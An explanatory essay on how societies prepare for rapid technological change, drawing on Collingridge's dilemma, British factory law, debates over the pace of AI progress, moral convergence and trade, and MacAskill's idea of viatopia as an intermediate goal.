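# How Societies Prepare for Rapid Technological Change, and the Use of Intermediate Checkpoints

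## Why fast technological change is hard to plan for

Governments, companies and households often have to make lasting decisions about a new technology, such as setting rules, spending money or training staff, before they know what its effects will be. *Preparedness* is the stock of plans, institutions, skills and reserves that a society has in place before a change arrives. A household prepares on a smaller scale by keeping a torch, some savings and a spare key with a neighbour.

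Planners who cannot see far ahead can still agree on *checkpoints*, points in a transition at which people examine progress, either before the transition continues or while it does. A house provides examples of four kinds. "The roof is on" is a *milestone*, a described state that shows how far the work has come but gives nobody permission to do anything. The wiring inspection is a *gate*, because the builder may not close up the walls until the wiring meets stated conditions and an inspector with the power to refuse has agreed. A cellar pump that switches on when water reaches a set height uses a *trigger*, a measured value that starts an action agreed in advance. A mortgage whose terms the bank and the owner go over every five years includes a *scheduled review*, a re-examination on a date fixed in advance, whether or not anything seems wrong.

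Checkpoints exist largely so that people can act before *lock-in*, when a choice has become very hard to reverse. For example, once a house's foundations have set, moving it two metres means knocking it down.

### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Technology tends to change faster than the laws and institutions that govern it, a mismatch known as the *pacing problem*. In *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018), the policy analyst Adam Thierer attributes the gap partly to users, who adopt new tools quickly and soon expect better ones, and partly to governments that have become dysfunctional and slow to adapt.

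Even a competent government would still face a harder problem, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people could steer it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). More diligent study at the start helps only to a limited extent because, as the law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, a young technology is still changing, and its effects become evident only once people have built it into products, deployed it widely and embedded it in social and economic life.

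Collingridge called the later condition entrenchment, and he thought it had several causes besides sunk money. Competitors race to perfect the same design and stop looking at alternatives. Experts whose careers depend on a technology defend it. Forecasts can also reinforce themselves, in what he called the hedging circle. Electricity planners assume generous growth in demand, just in case, and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and use more, and the growth then seems to confirm the forecast. Genus and Stirling add a case about expertise that is relevant to anyone setting a trigger. In the 1930s one scientist, Kehoe, so dominated research on lead in the environment that his findings came to determine the limit for safe exposure, which was wrong.

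Collingridge recommended choosing decisions that people can correct cheaply. He defined the *control cost* of a decision as the cost of applying a remedy if it proves mistaken. Where nobody can estimate that cost beforehand, he favoured options with low fixed costs, since less money is lost if they are abandoned. He also advised keeping several technical options open and choosing systems of many small units over a few very large ones. For example, a town that buys ten buses can sell three of them if it needs fewer, but it could not easily recover the money spent on a tram tunnel. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and he examined them in tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

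The small, flexible systems Collingridge recommended give up economies of scale. He also wanted the people whom a technology affects to have a say, but, as Genus and Stirling point out, he never explained how to identify them or how they would prevail against stronger parties. His general rule, that society should avoid decisions it cannot take in small steps, is hard to follow because some technologies can only be adopted on a large scale, and a country that declines one may see a rival adopt it.

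### Wages and law in industrial Britain

British industrialisation is a common test case for how long a society takes to adjust. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared output per worker with the real wage, which is the wage adjusted for the cost of living. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and the real wage by 12%. Over the next sixty years, the real wage rose by 123% and output per worker by 90%. The worst period was from 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew 0.63% a year and the real wage did not grow.

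Allen argues that the new mechanical techniques raised the demand for capital, so the rate of profit climbed from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the middle of the nineteenth, while capital's share of national income rose from 20% to over 40%. Savings from those profits paid for more machinery. Wages began to rise with productivity once the stock of capital had caught up with what the new techniques required, but by then a man who had entered a mill in 1800 would have been old or dead.

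The size of the lag remains in dispute. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, calculates that Allen's method gives 39%, not 46%. Using newer national accounts, he finds a modest gap between 1770 and 1820, when output per worker rose 15.9% and real earnings rose 11.6%. He also finds no fall in workers' share of national income, which he puts at 55.8% in 1800 and 60.2% in 1860. Much of the disagreement comes from how wages are adjusted for prices. Manufactures such as cotton cloth were getting cheaper faster than the things workers bought, so Crafts found more wage growth when he used the prices of what Britain produced than when he used the cost of living. The prices of what Britain produced are the right measure for calculating how national income was divided. He also notes that population growth had roughly tripled, to 1.13% a year, and that in earlier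 times such growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter.

Living standards seem to have risen very slowly for about fifty years. It is less settled whether employers took the gains or there were few gains to take, though Crafts's figures support the view that there were few. Anyone who cites the period as proof that new machines impoverish a generation is relying on the disputed part of the evidence.

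The delay in the law is easier to date. According to UK Parliament's *Early factory legislation*, cotton mills employed some 20,000 apprentices in 1800, many of them orphans and often under ten years old. Parliament passed its first factory law in 1802 and spent most of the century correcting it.

| Year | What the Act added | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 1802 | No night work and a 12-hour limit for apprentices; some schooling | Local visitors, often acquaintances of the owners |
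| 1819 | No children under 9 in cotton mills; 12-hour limit under 16 | Still no reliable means |
| 1831 | 12-hour limit under 18 | No procedure |
| 1833 | Woollen mills included; 8-hour limit for ages 9 to 13 | Four inspectors for 4,000 mills |
| 1844 | Fences around dangerous machinery; 12-hour limit for women | Failure to fence a criminal offence |
| 1847 | 10-hour limit for women and for ages 13 to 18 | Owners exploited loopholes until further Acts closed them |
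| 1867 | All factories with 50 or more workers, and some industries of any size | Difficult across so many workplaces |

This record reflects a lack of enforcement rather than ignorance. Sir Robert Peel, the MP who promoted the 1802 Act, owned factories and knew what went on in them, but Parliament had no one to check that owners complied. Innes, in *Origins of the Factory Acts*, describes what a House of Lords committee found in 1819: magistrates had largely stopped appointing visitors, the remaining visitors rarely reported, and fewer and fewer owners registered. Salaried inspectors arrived only in 1833, thirty-one years after the first rule. Each had a thousand mills to cover, and UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act* notes that owners widely evaded the law as a result. Even the 1867 extension, which UK Parliament's *Later factory legislation* calls a landmark, ran into the same shortage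 of enforcement. The 1802 Act did give later campaigners a starting point, but Parliament took decades to build the means to apply a rule it had written in one session.

Parliament corrected itself one Act at a time, much as Collingridge would have advised. It could move slowly partly because the economy was also growing slowly. Crafts estimates that output per worker grew by a little under 0.4% a year in the six decades after 1770.

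### The dispute about speed

Artificial intelligence has raised the question of how much time societies will have to prepare. *Frontier models* are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. *Alignment* is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. *Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

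MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI that can replace human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929, less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War takes seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a different and much riskier course.

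If every process ran ten times faster, including human thought and action, history would follow the same path and finish sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this point, and they worry instead about uneven acceleration. People do not think, learn or negotiate faster when technology advances faster, so speeding up technology has the same effect as slowing down everyone who must respond to it. A variant of the thought experiment shows this more clearly than the moon landing does. In this version, technology advances as far as it did between 1925 and 2025, over the same hundred years, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

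Official procedures can also be slow. The committee that advised the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on emergency use of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine met almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one reason may be a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. The rule could explain only about half the wait, but a required notice period stays the same length however fast the science moves. Research would also speed up unevenly. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in fields that rely heavily on reasoning and simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller gains where progress depends on slow experiments, as in drug development. New designs might then accumulate faster than anyone could test them.

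MacAskill and Moorhouse base their case that a compressed century could happen on a comparison of growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. In early 2025, the computing power available to run AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the efficiency of running a model of given ability was improving about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would let developers run 25 times as many AI "researchers" each year as the year before. This growth barely affects total research effort while AI does little of the world's research, but once AI effort equals human effort, the total begins to multiply every year. The argument holds only if the trends continue until AI reaches that point, and if the extra research turns into working technology without long waits for experiments, factories or permits. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that human decision-making would struggle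 to keep up, though not that a compressed century would be worse than an ordinary one. They argue that people should start preparing now because they cannot leave every problem to later AI systems.

Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, set out the main opposing view in a 2025 essay and restated it that September in a guide on their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. They expect its effects to be profound but to arrive slowly, even if models keep improving fast. A developer has to build a capable model, a company has to turn it into a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Better models do little to speed up the last two steps. Nearly a year after the first "thinking" models came out, hardly anyone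 was using these models, which reason at length before they answer. Use jumped only when OpenAI's GPT-5 introduced automatic model selection. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to them, quotes their example of a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, which seemed accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases once hospitals used it. Regulation slows adoption further. Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that the effects may come gradually at first but denies that a gradual start makes AI continuous with past technologies. That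 objection seems logically right, though it does not establish that AI will break with the pattern of past technologies.

Part of the disagreement arises because Narayanan and Kapoor focus on how AI spreads through farms, hospitals and offices, while the compressed century depends on research. A developer can set a new model to work on its successor without persuading a hospital to buy anything. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that recursive self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside the systems, where better technical design cannot remove them. They also judged in September 2025 that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. That judgement is a year old and may be out of date, but they say their argument does not depend on it. Their argument is persuasive for anything that needs customers,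 permits or new habits, but less so for a weapon or a cyberattack, which needs only one willing user. For catastrophic risks of that sort, they recommend resilience, meaning policy that can adapt quickly to unforeseen effects.

Slow adoption would not make those effects easier to foresee. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published predictions for the years up to 2026. He later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario built on a much faster timetable. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions eerily accurate but say that his predictions about society mostly pointed the wrong way, and he has conceded the point about society. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore putting effort into measuring the present. They plan to turn the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, their test system for AI agents, into an early warning of when agents have become capable enough to transform particular kinds of real-world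 work.

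## Can people agree on a future to aim for?

Better measurements of AI would help people prepare for it, but would not settle which future they want. People might already want the same future, as two neighbours who share a garden might both want vegetables. They might want different futures now and come to want the same one after enough thought, as when one neighbour wants roses until he learns that they will not grow in that soil. Or they might go on disagreeing and strike a bargain that gives each side most of what it wants, such as planting vegetables at one end of the garden and roses at the other. The neighbours' disagreement today is little evidence of whether they could agree to divide the garden.

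### What people say they want now

International polls on AI mostly measure mood. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked adults in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. Across the countries, a median of 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited and 42% were equally concerned and excited. About half of Americans were more concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Even if most people worldwide were worried, that would not mean they agreed on a future to aim for, because they may worry about different things, such as their jobs or their religion.

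People who write about the long-run future of AI may be closer to agreement. In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, Ramsahoye (2026) reviewed work from several overlapping research communities, including AI alignment and effective altruism. He suggests that their nearest thing to a consensus is a world of many different communities that people can join or leave, an idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). These writers are a small and like-minded group, and the framework they share leaves daily life to each community. Supporters would still have to settle the difficult question of who controls the borders between communities. If the borders are too open, one expansionist culture could absorb the rest, and if they are too closed, nobody can leave a bad community.

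Agreement on a general goal often weakens when people learn what they would have to accept to reach it. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, reports six online surveys of Americans. In one, 76% of respondents thought it more moral for a driverless car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Respondents were still reluctant to buy such a car and preferred one that would protect the people inside. The choices were hypothetical, but the gap between moral judgment and buying preference was large. Political agreement may weaken in a similar way. In Pew's survey, the median share of people who trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively was 55%, compared with 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. A call for international rules might therefore win wide support, then lose much of it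 once someone named the regulator.

MacAskill and Moorhouse offer an explanation in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, the research institute that MacAskill directs. People with very different values all want health, money and freedom, because these are useful for almost any purpose. Two people could each list improvements to the world and both put curing easily treated diseases and ending extreme poverty first. Further down, their lists would start to differ, and eventually one person's next step would rule out the other's. Social pressure also makes people seem to agree more than they do, and it can change what they believe. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

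### Whether moral views are converging

The World Values Survey, which has polled national samples since 1981, is the longest record of whether countries' values are converging. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries to 40 questions that appeared in every wave. They put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them by country and measured how widely the averages were spread. The spread grew on 27 of the 40 questions, including by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on the importance of obedience in children. In Australia, the share of respondents who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% in the country's first survey to 18% in the latest, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%.

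Neighbouring countries grew more alike over the same period. The statistical link between being close on the map and having similar values roughly doubled, from 0.16 to 0.35. The global divergence also seems to have slowed. Jackson and Medvedev found that, among 33 countries with data from all three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but no further apart in the 2010s.

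Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, studied 33 moral issues in 94 societies, partly with the same survey data, and their results give more reason to expect convergence. They start from the idea that arguments about harm, fairness and liberty appeal to nearly everyone, whereas arguments about loyalty, authority and purity appeal mainly to moral conservatives. An opinion that harm, fairness and liberty support better than its opposite therefore has an advantage in debate. In their model, liberals move towards that opinion first and conservatives follow, because they keep meeting people who hold it. The change among conservatives in one time step is

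*d × s × q × (l − c)*

where *d* is the chance that a person meets an argument for someone else's opinion, *s* is the chance that an argument from the other side persuades a conservative, *q* is the share of liberals in the population, and *l* and *c* are the shares of liberals and conservatives who already hold the favoured opinion. Conservatives keep moving as long as they lag behind liberals, and they move faster where liberals are numerous. Strimling and colleagues found that this kind of advantage did predict how norms changed worldwide, and that it had a stronger effect in societies that rely more on arguments about harm, fairness and liberty.

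Countries can move in the same direction and still grow further apart. Between 2000 and about 2020, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them widened by half. If Strimling and colleagues' model is right, such gaps are temporary, because the favoured opinion eventually wins everywhere. The model would fit the slowdown that Jackson and Medvedev found. It fits less well with Pakistan's growing attachment to obedience and with the flat average across Asia and Africa on the questions that divided countries most. We cannot tell from a few decades of data whether the slower countries will catch up.

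People on opposite sides of a moral question seem to understand each other's reasons, which is a useful basis for negotiation. Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021), in *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*, surveyed people in the United States and the United Kingdom about which concerns, such as fairness or authority, apply to which opinions. Within each country, liberals and conservatives gave largely similar answers, as did young and old. But this research concerns issues such as divorce and the death penalty, and people who agreed on all of them could still want very different things for the next thousand years.

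### Why a near-best future could be a narrow target

Agreement matters more if some peaceful and prosperous futures would be much better than others. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays written partly with Moorhouse, argues that they would be. MacAskill thinks that if humanity survives this century, its future will probably be less than 10% as good as the best it could realistically achieve.

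To give such percentages meaning, MacAskill and Moorhouse assign extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. "Best feasible" means how things would turn out with one-in-ten-thousand good luck. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. They call a future above 0.5 mostly great and one above 0.9 near-best. They admit that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious, since it implies that this coin toss is better than many futures that sound wonderful.

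One of those is a future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live happily and do almost anything they like, bargaining has replaced war, and the Earth is a natural paradise. MacAskill and Moorhouse then look for ways this future could still fall far short. Its citizens might own vast numbers of digital minds and never ask whether these minds deserved better. They might stay in one solar system, which would be an enormous loss to anyone who thinks more happy lives make a better world. If they did spread across the galaxy, they might fill it with beings who feel constant bliss but have no friendships, knowledge or freedom. People would disagree about whether that last outcome was close to ideal or close to worthless.

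MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest treating the value of a future as the product of several factors. If there are ten independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and the treatment of digital minds, and a society scores 0.8 out of 1 on each, the product is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 0.11. The society would need about 0.93 on every factor to reach 0.5. A score of 0.1 on any one factor would limit the product to 0.1, even if the other nine scores were perfect.

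In the paper's own version, a future's value is found by multiplying its factors together, and each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future has a value of about 0.03. A future that beats three quarters of the alternatives has a value of 0.034, and only one in a thousand reaches 0.48.

Much of this result comes from multiplying the factors. If goods add up instead, a happy and free society keeps the value of its happiness and freedom even if everyone in it is rather alike. Treating the factors as independent also lowers the numbers, because a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably get other things right too. If the five factors always rose and fell together, the average future would be worth about 0.17, more than five times as much as if they were independent. The result also depends on how many factors the model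 includes. The critique *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that a list of hundreds could make the average future worth almost nothing. It also objects that the model leaves out futures worse than extinction, such as one in which humanity spreads suffering wildlife across the universe. Allowing negative factors would not fix this, because two negative scores would multiply to a positive one.

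MacAskill and Moorhouse also have an argument that does not depend on multiplying factors together. On some moral views, value keeps growing in proportion to the resources devoted to the right use. A mostly great future then requires nearly all available resources to go to one very specific purpose, and few futures would meet that condition. A person who cares mainly that people can live as they choose may still find common-sense utopia good enough. How hard it is to reach a mostly great future therefore depends on which moral view is correct, and MacAskill and Moorhouse have not shown that the less demanding views are wrong. MacAskill thinks it would be a great mistake to commit to a particular vision now. He would rather aim for viatopia, an intermediate state from which society could find its way to a near-best future.

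### Whether reflection would bring people together

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Forethought therefore asks whether people would aim at the best future under good conditions, with plenty of time and advice from highly capable AI. This would require their views to converge in a way that is *widespread* (most people with power share the view), *accurate* (the view is correct) and *motivating* (they act on it). Many people believe they should give more to charity but do not, so their agreement is not motivating. People must also be motivated by a wish to do what is best, whatever that proves to be. A campaigner who would continue with her cause after learning that it did harm does not meet this condition.

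MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people will agree on a future to aim for, partly because people have done so little moral reflection so far. Their views could diverge as they reflect more, just as two walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. AI advisers might correct the factual mistakes and bad logic that cause some of today's disputes, but people would choose their own advisers. Politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, and citizens could do the same with AI advisers.

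Past moral progress is weaker evidence of future progress than it looks. People raised with modern values will naturally think that history has moved in the right direction. Much of the progress also happened because mistreated groups protested and organised. Chickens cannot do this, though people slaughter about 200 million of them each day, and developers could design digital minds that never complain.

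Greater wealth might make people more generous, since another house means little to someone who owns ten, but so far the effect has been small. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year. At a 5% return, their wealth would earn $800 billion a year, so they give away about 6% of that income. Richer people may also find new things to want for themselves, such as more galaxies than their rivals have.

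Their central argument is that people may fail to agree whether or not there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks. If there are, the correct view may strike most people as alien, and they may ignore it after learning it, or avoid learning it. If there are not, people's views depend on where they start and how they reflect, and nothing makes those views converge. Even two people who both came to believe that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on which experiences are the most valuable, including experiences that nobody has yet had.

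The second half of the dilemma is persuasive only if the target is narrow, because people who would accept a wide range of good futures need not agree on which experience is best. The first half assumes that people would find moral facts by reflecting, and *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* argues that this assumption needs justification. If moral knowledge instead comes from something like a sense, an AI adviser without that sense could mislead people. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, below 1% of what it could be. He now puts it at 5% to 10%, partly because people who never come to agree might still trade.

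### Bargains between people who still disagree

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) had already argued that groups with different values may each expect to do better by compromising than by fighting a winner-takes-all conflict. Forethought gives an example in which most people want a common-sense utopia and a small group wants to create as much happiness as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other galaxy within reach, both get a future close to the best they can imagine. The bargain works because the two groups want different things from different resources, and the majority has little use for the galaxies it gives up.

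Two groups can sometimes share the same resources. A group that values only bliss and one that values wisdom might build a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Sharing is harder when both views are demanding. Two people who believe worship is the most important thing in life but worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. They want the same land and buildings for purposes they cannot combine.

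Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) puts a limit on the gains in such cases. If two people each own a galaxy and each always wants more of their own ideal, the best possible trade makes both galaxies nearly perfect by both standards. That only doubles what each would have had alone. Larger gains need something that everyone values a little, such as new civilisations of flourishing people. The essay imagines 10 billion people with $100 trillion between them. Each person's satisfaction is

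*√x + 0.025y + 0.000000000005g*

where *x* is the person's spending on ordinary comforts, *y* is spending on private projects that nobody else values, and *g* is total spending, by everyone, on the shared good.

| Who controls the money | Comforts | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
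| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

For someone acting alone, a dollar spent on a private project is worth 0.025 and a dollar spent on the shared good is worth almost nothing. If everyone agrees to contribute a dollar, the shared good receives $10 billion, which is worth 0.05 to each person, so they would all be better off switching. Each person would gain even more if only the others paid, which is why governments usually fund shared goods through taxes. Forethought found no easy way to fund them by voluntary contract, even with very advanced technology. The result also depends on the formula. Some people seem to give a fixed share of their money to each kind of good whatever it costs, and coordination would not make them spend more on the shared one.

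Threats could destroy the gains from any of these bargains. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over what he owns. If he gives in, he loses his resources, and if he refuses and she carries out the threat, he gets a world he regards as terrible. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that on views that give suffering more weight than happiness, even a small share of resources used to carry out threats could cancel most of the good in the future. They are not confident that groups with different values would agree on a legal system to prevent this.

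Concentrated power is another obstacle. If only a few people hold all the resources, there may be nobody to bargain for a correct but unusual view. MacAskill and Moorhouse's hopes for trade require a meaningful minority, perhaps as few as one person in a million, to hold the correct view and want to act on it. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls that a very specific and possibly unlikely set of conditions. Majority rule does not solve this problem, because a majority can ban something it cares little about even if a minority values it above everything else.

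### Older arguments about shared aims

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper attacked what he called utopian engineering, in which rulers choose an ideal society and rebuild everything to match it. He thought people have no rational way to settle disputes about the ideal, so the planners end up using force. They also change so much at once that they cannot tell which change caused which result. Popper recommended fighting the most urgent evils one at a time, partly because people find it easier to agree that hunger is bad than to agree on what a perfect society looks like. His objection to governing by a blueprint still allows reformers to hope privately for an ideal state, and it leaves room for a general aim that people can revise.

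Popper later added an argument from the growth of knowledge. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* quotes his remark that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow" against people who try to rank possible long-run futures. This is a strong objection to a detailed vision, because any such vision contains guesses about what people will discover and come to value. It is a weaker objection to MacAskill, who also says that we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like. But he assumes that a complete ranking exists, even if nobody knows it yet.

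In "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958) and "The Pursuit of the Ideal" (1988), Isaiah Berlin argued that the things people rightly value, such as liberty and equality or justice and mercy, can conflict, and that no society could have all of them in full. He thought further reflection would not remove the conflict, because it does not come from ignorance. Of the positions here, Berlin's most directly challenges the idea of a single shared vision, even a vague one. It also raises a problem for *Better Futures*, in which MacAskill and Moorhouse consider only moral views that rank any two futures as better, worse or equally good. If some good futures cannot be compared, then "90% as good as the best" may have no meaning. Berlin did think that people share some basic values, and that a society's first duty is to avoid extreme suffering.

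John Rawls started from the fact that free people keep disagreeing about religion and the good life. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that they could still support the same basic principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own beliefs. A Catholic and an atheist might both defend freedom of conscience, the Catholic because faith must be free to be sincere and the atheist because no church should hold power over her. Rawls called this an *overlapping consensus*. His view suggests asking a society to agree on fair terms for living together rather than to adopt one idea of the good life.

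Rawls distinguished such a consensus from a truce, which each side keeps only while it is too weak to win. Moral trade looks more like the truce. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the outcome of a bargain depends on each party's power and on what would happen without a deal. A group that grew much stronger would have a reason to reopen the bargain, unless something could force it to comply. Rawls's citizens would keep to their principles after a shift in power because they believe in them. However, the survey evidence on countries' diverging values suggests that this kind of consensus would be easier to find within a region than across the world.

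Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, asked for less agreement than Rawls did. In "Incompletely Theorized Agreements" (1995), he observed that people can often settle a particular case while disagreeing about the theory behind it. One person may want to protect an endangered species because God made it, and another because it may yield a medicine, but both can vote for the same law. This makes a shared vision less necessary, though it isn't an argument against having one. A union member worried about jobs and a general worried about weapons could both support inspecting a new AI system before its release. But they would have agreed on very little else, and if the inspectors found that a system endangered jobs but not security, they would argue again about what the inspection was for.

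## Aiming for a good intermediate state

People who disagree about the best future may still agree on what would put them in a good position to look for it. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), William MacAskill uses the word *viatopia* for a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future is. He compares aiming for it to being lost in the wilderness, where adventurers may not know where to go but know they should climb to higher ground and look around. He wants people to aim for viatopia during the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every field.

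A footnote in the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, gives a numerical threshold for being "on track". A society is a viatopia if the expected value of its future (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability) is at least 0.5 on the scale from *Better Futures*, which runs from 0 for extinction to 1. Taken literally, this definition has some odd results. A society with a 60% chance of a future worth 0.9 and a 40% chance of extinction would qualify, at 0.54, while a perfectly safe society certain to reach a future worth 0.4 would not. For people who doubt that anyone can score futures this way, MacAskill offers another definition, which requires a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. The society with a 40% chance of extinction would presumably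 not meet this definition.

### What the intermediate state would contain

Rawls called all-purpose goods, such as health and money, primary goods. MacAskill suggests that there are also *societal primary goods*, which would help a society whatever future its people were aiming for. His examples are material abundance, scientific knowledge and technological capability, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe.

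A rich, peaceful and inventive society could still be heading for a terrible future, so he adds conditions that would help it choose a better one. It would keep many different futures possible. Its people would be able and willing to reflect on their values, better arguments would win out in public debate over time, and decision-making would help people get what they value. These arrangements would also be hard to overturn.

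The list is too vague to settle most decisions, such as how much abundance a society should give up for a little less risk. A reader of Forethought's newsletter also objected to the word "we", commenting that if people were capable of a productive discussion about where to go, they would have had it already. MacAskill calls the list provisional and plans to describe viatopia more concretely in later essays. The list can still rule out some options. For example, a treaty that gave one government permanent control of all advanced AI would fail the condition about keeping futures possible.

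Two of the conditions also conflict, because making an arrangement stable means making it hard to reverse, which closes off options. In a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, MacAskill proposes locking in a process of deliberation that leaves room for experiment, and compares this to the US Constitutional Convention. The comparison is useful partly because the Convention failed to separate process from outcome. Article V protected the Atlantic slave trade from amendment until 1808, and it still guarantees every state an equal vote in the Senate unless that state consents to lose it. Anyone who designs a process has to decide who takes part and who can block a change, and those decisions favour some outcomes over others. MacAskill favours spreading power widely among humans, AIs and future generations, but leaves open how widely.

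### Speeding up or slowing down

Suppose a new AI system can design medicines ten times faster than human researchers, but would also help someone design a dangerous virus. A government has to decide whether to speed up or slow down the system's release.

A utopian would decide what to do about the system by picturing the ideal society. If that society has no disease, the government should push ahead, and if it has no advanced machines, the government should ban the system. Facts about the system itself matter little in either case. MacAskill rejects this approach because, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, supposedly perfect societies have looked dystopian to later generations, and he expects that our visions of a perfect society would too.

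The futurist Kevin Kelly coined the word *protopia* in 2011 for a future that is only slightly better each year. Improving by 1% a year would make the world about 2.7 times better after a century, and 2% about seven times better. Kelly expects every solution to bring new problems, as ships brought shipwrecks, but thinks people end up with more choices each time. People guide a technology by watching it in use, comparing its harms with the harms it replaced, and inventing remedies. A protopian government would therefore probably release the system, watch what happened and correct the faults.

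MacAskill worries that fixing one urgent problem at a time would encourage people to pursue short-term gains at the expense of the long term. It also gives them no way to rank several huge problems that arrive together. Kelly allows for some caution. He wants institutions to prevent disasters such as nuclear war or an asteroid strike, which would interrupt the compounding that protopia depends on. But he expects people to need decades to understand the benefits and drawbacks of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. His method of watching and correcting works poorly if a more powerful system replaces each one before people understand it.

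A viatopian government would ask which pace would leave society best placed to make later decisions. It might speed up vaccine research and the screening of synthetic DNA orders, hold back features that help design viruses until those defences worked, and accept that some cures would arrive later. *Viatopia and Buy-In* (Arel, 2025) recommends this kind of mixture, with unpredictable and dangerous uses of AI slowed down and uses in health, education and government sped up.

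In this case the protopian and the viatopian might end up with similar policies, because both can see the danger of a deadly virus. They would be more likely to differ if the government proposed to give one company permanent control of all medical AI. Cures would keep arriving, so someone who fixed only urgent problems would see nothing to fix. A viatopian would object that nobody could choose differently later. Kelly might object too, since he advises against reducing options. MacAskill's criticism therefore applies more strongly to someone who fixes only urgent problems than to Kelly.

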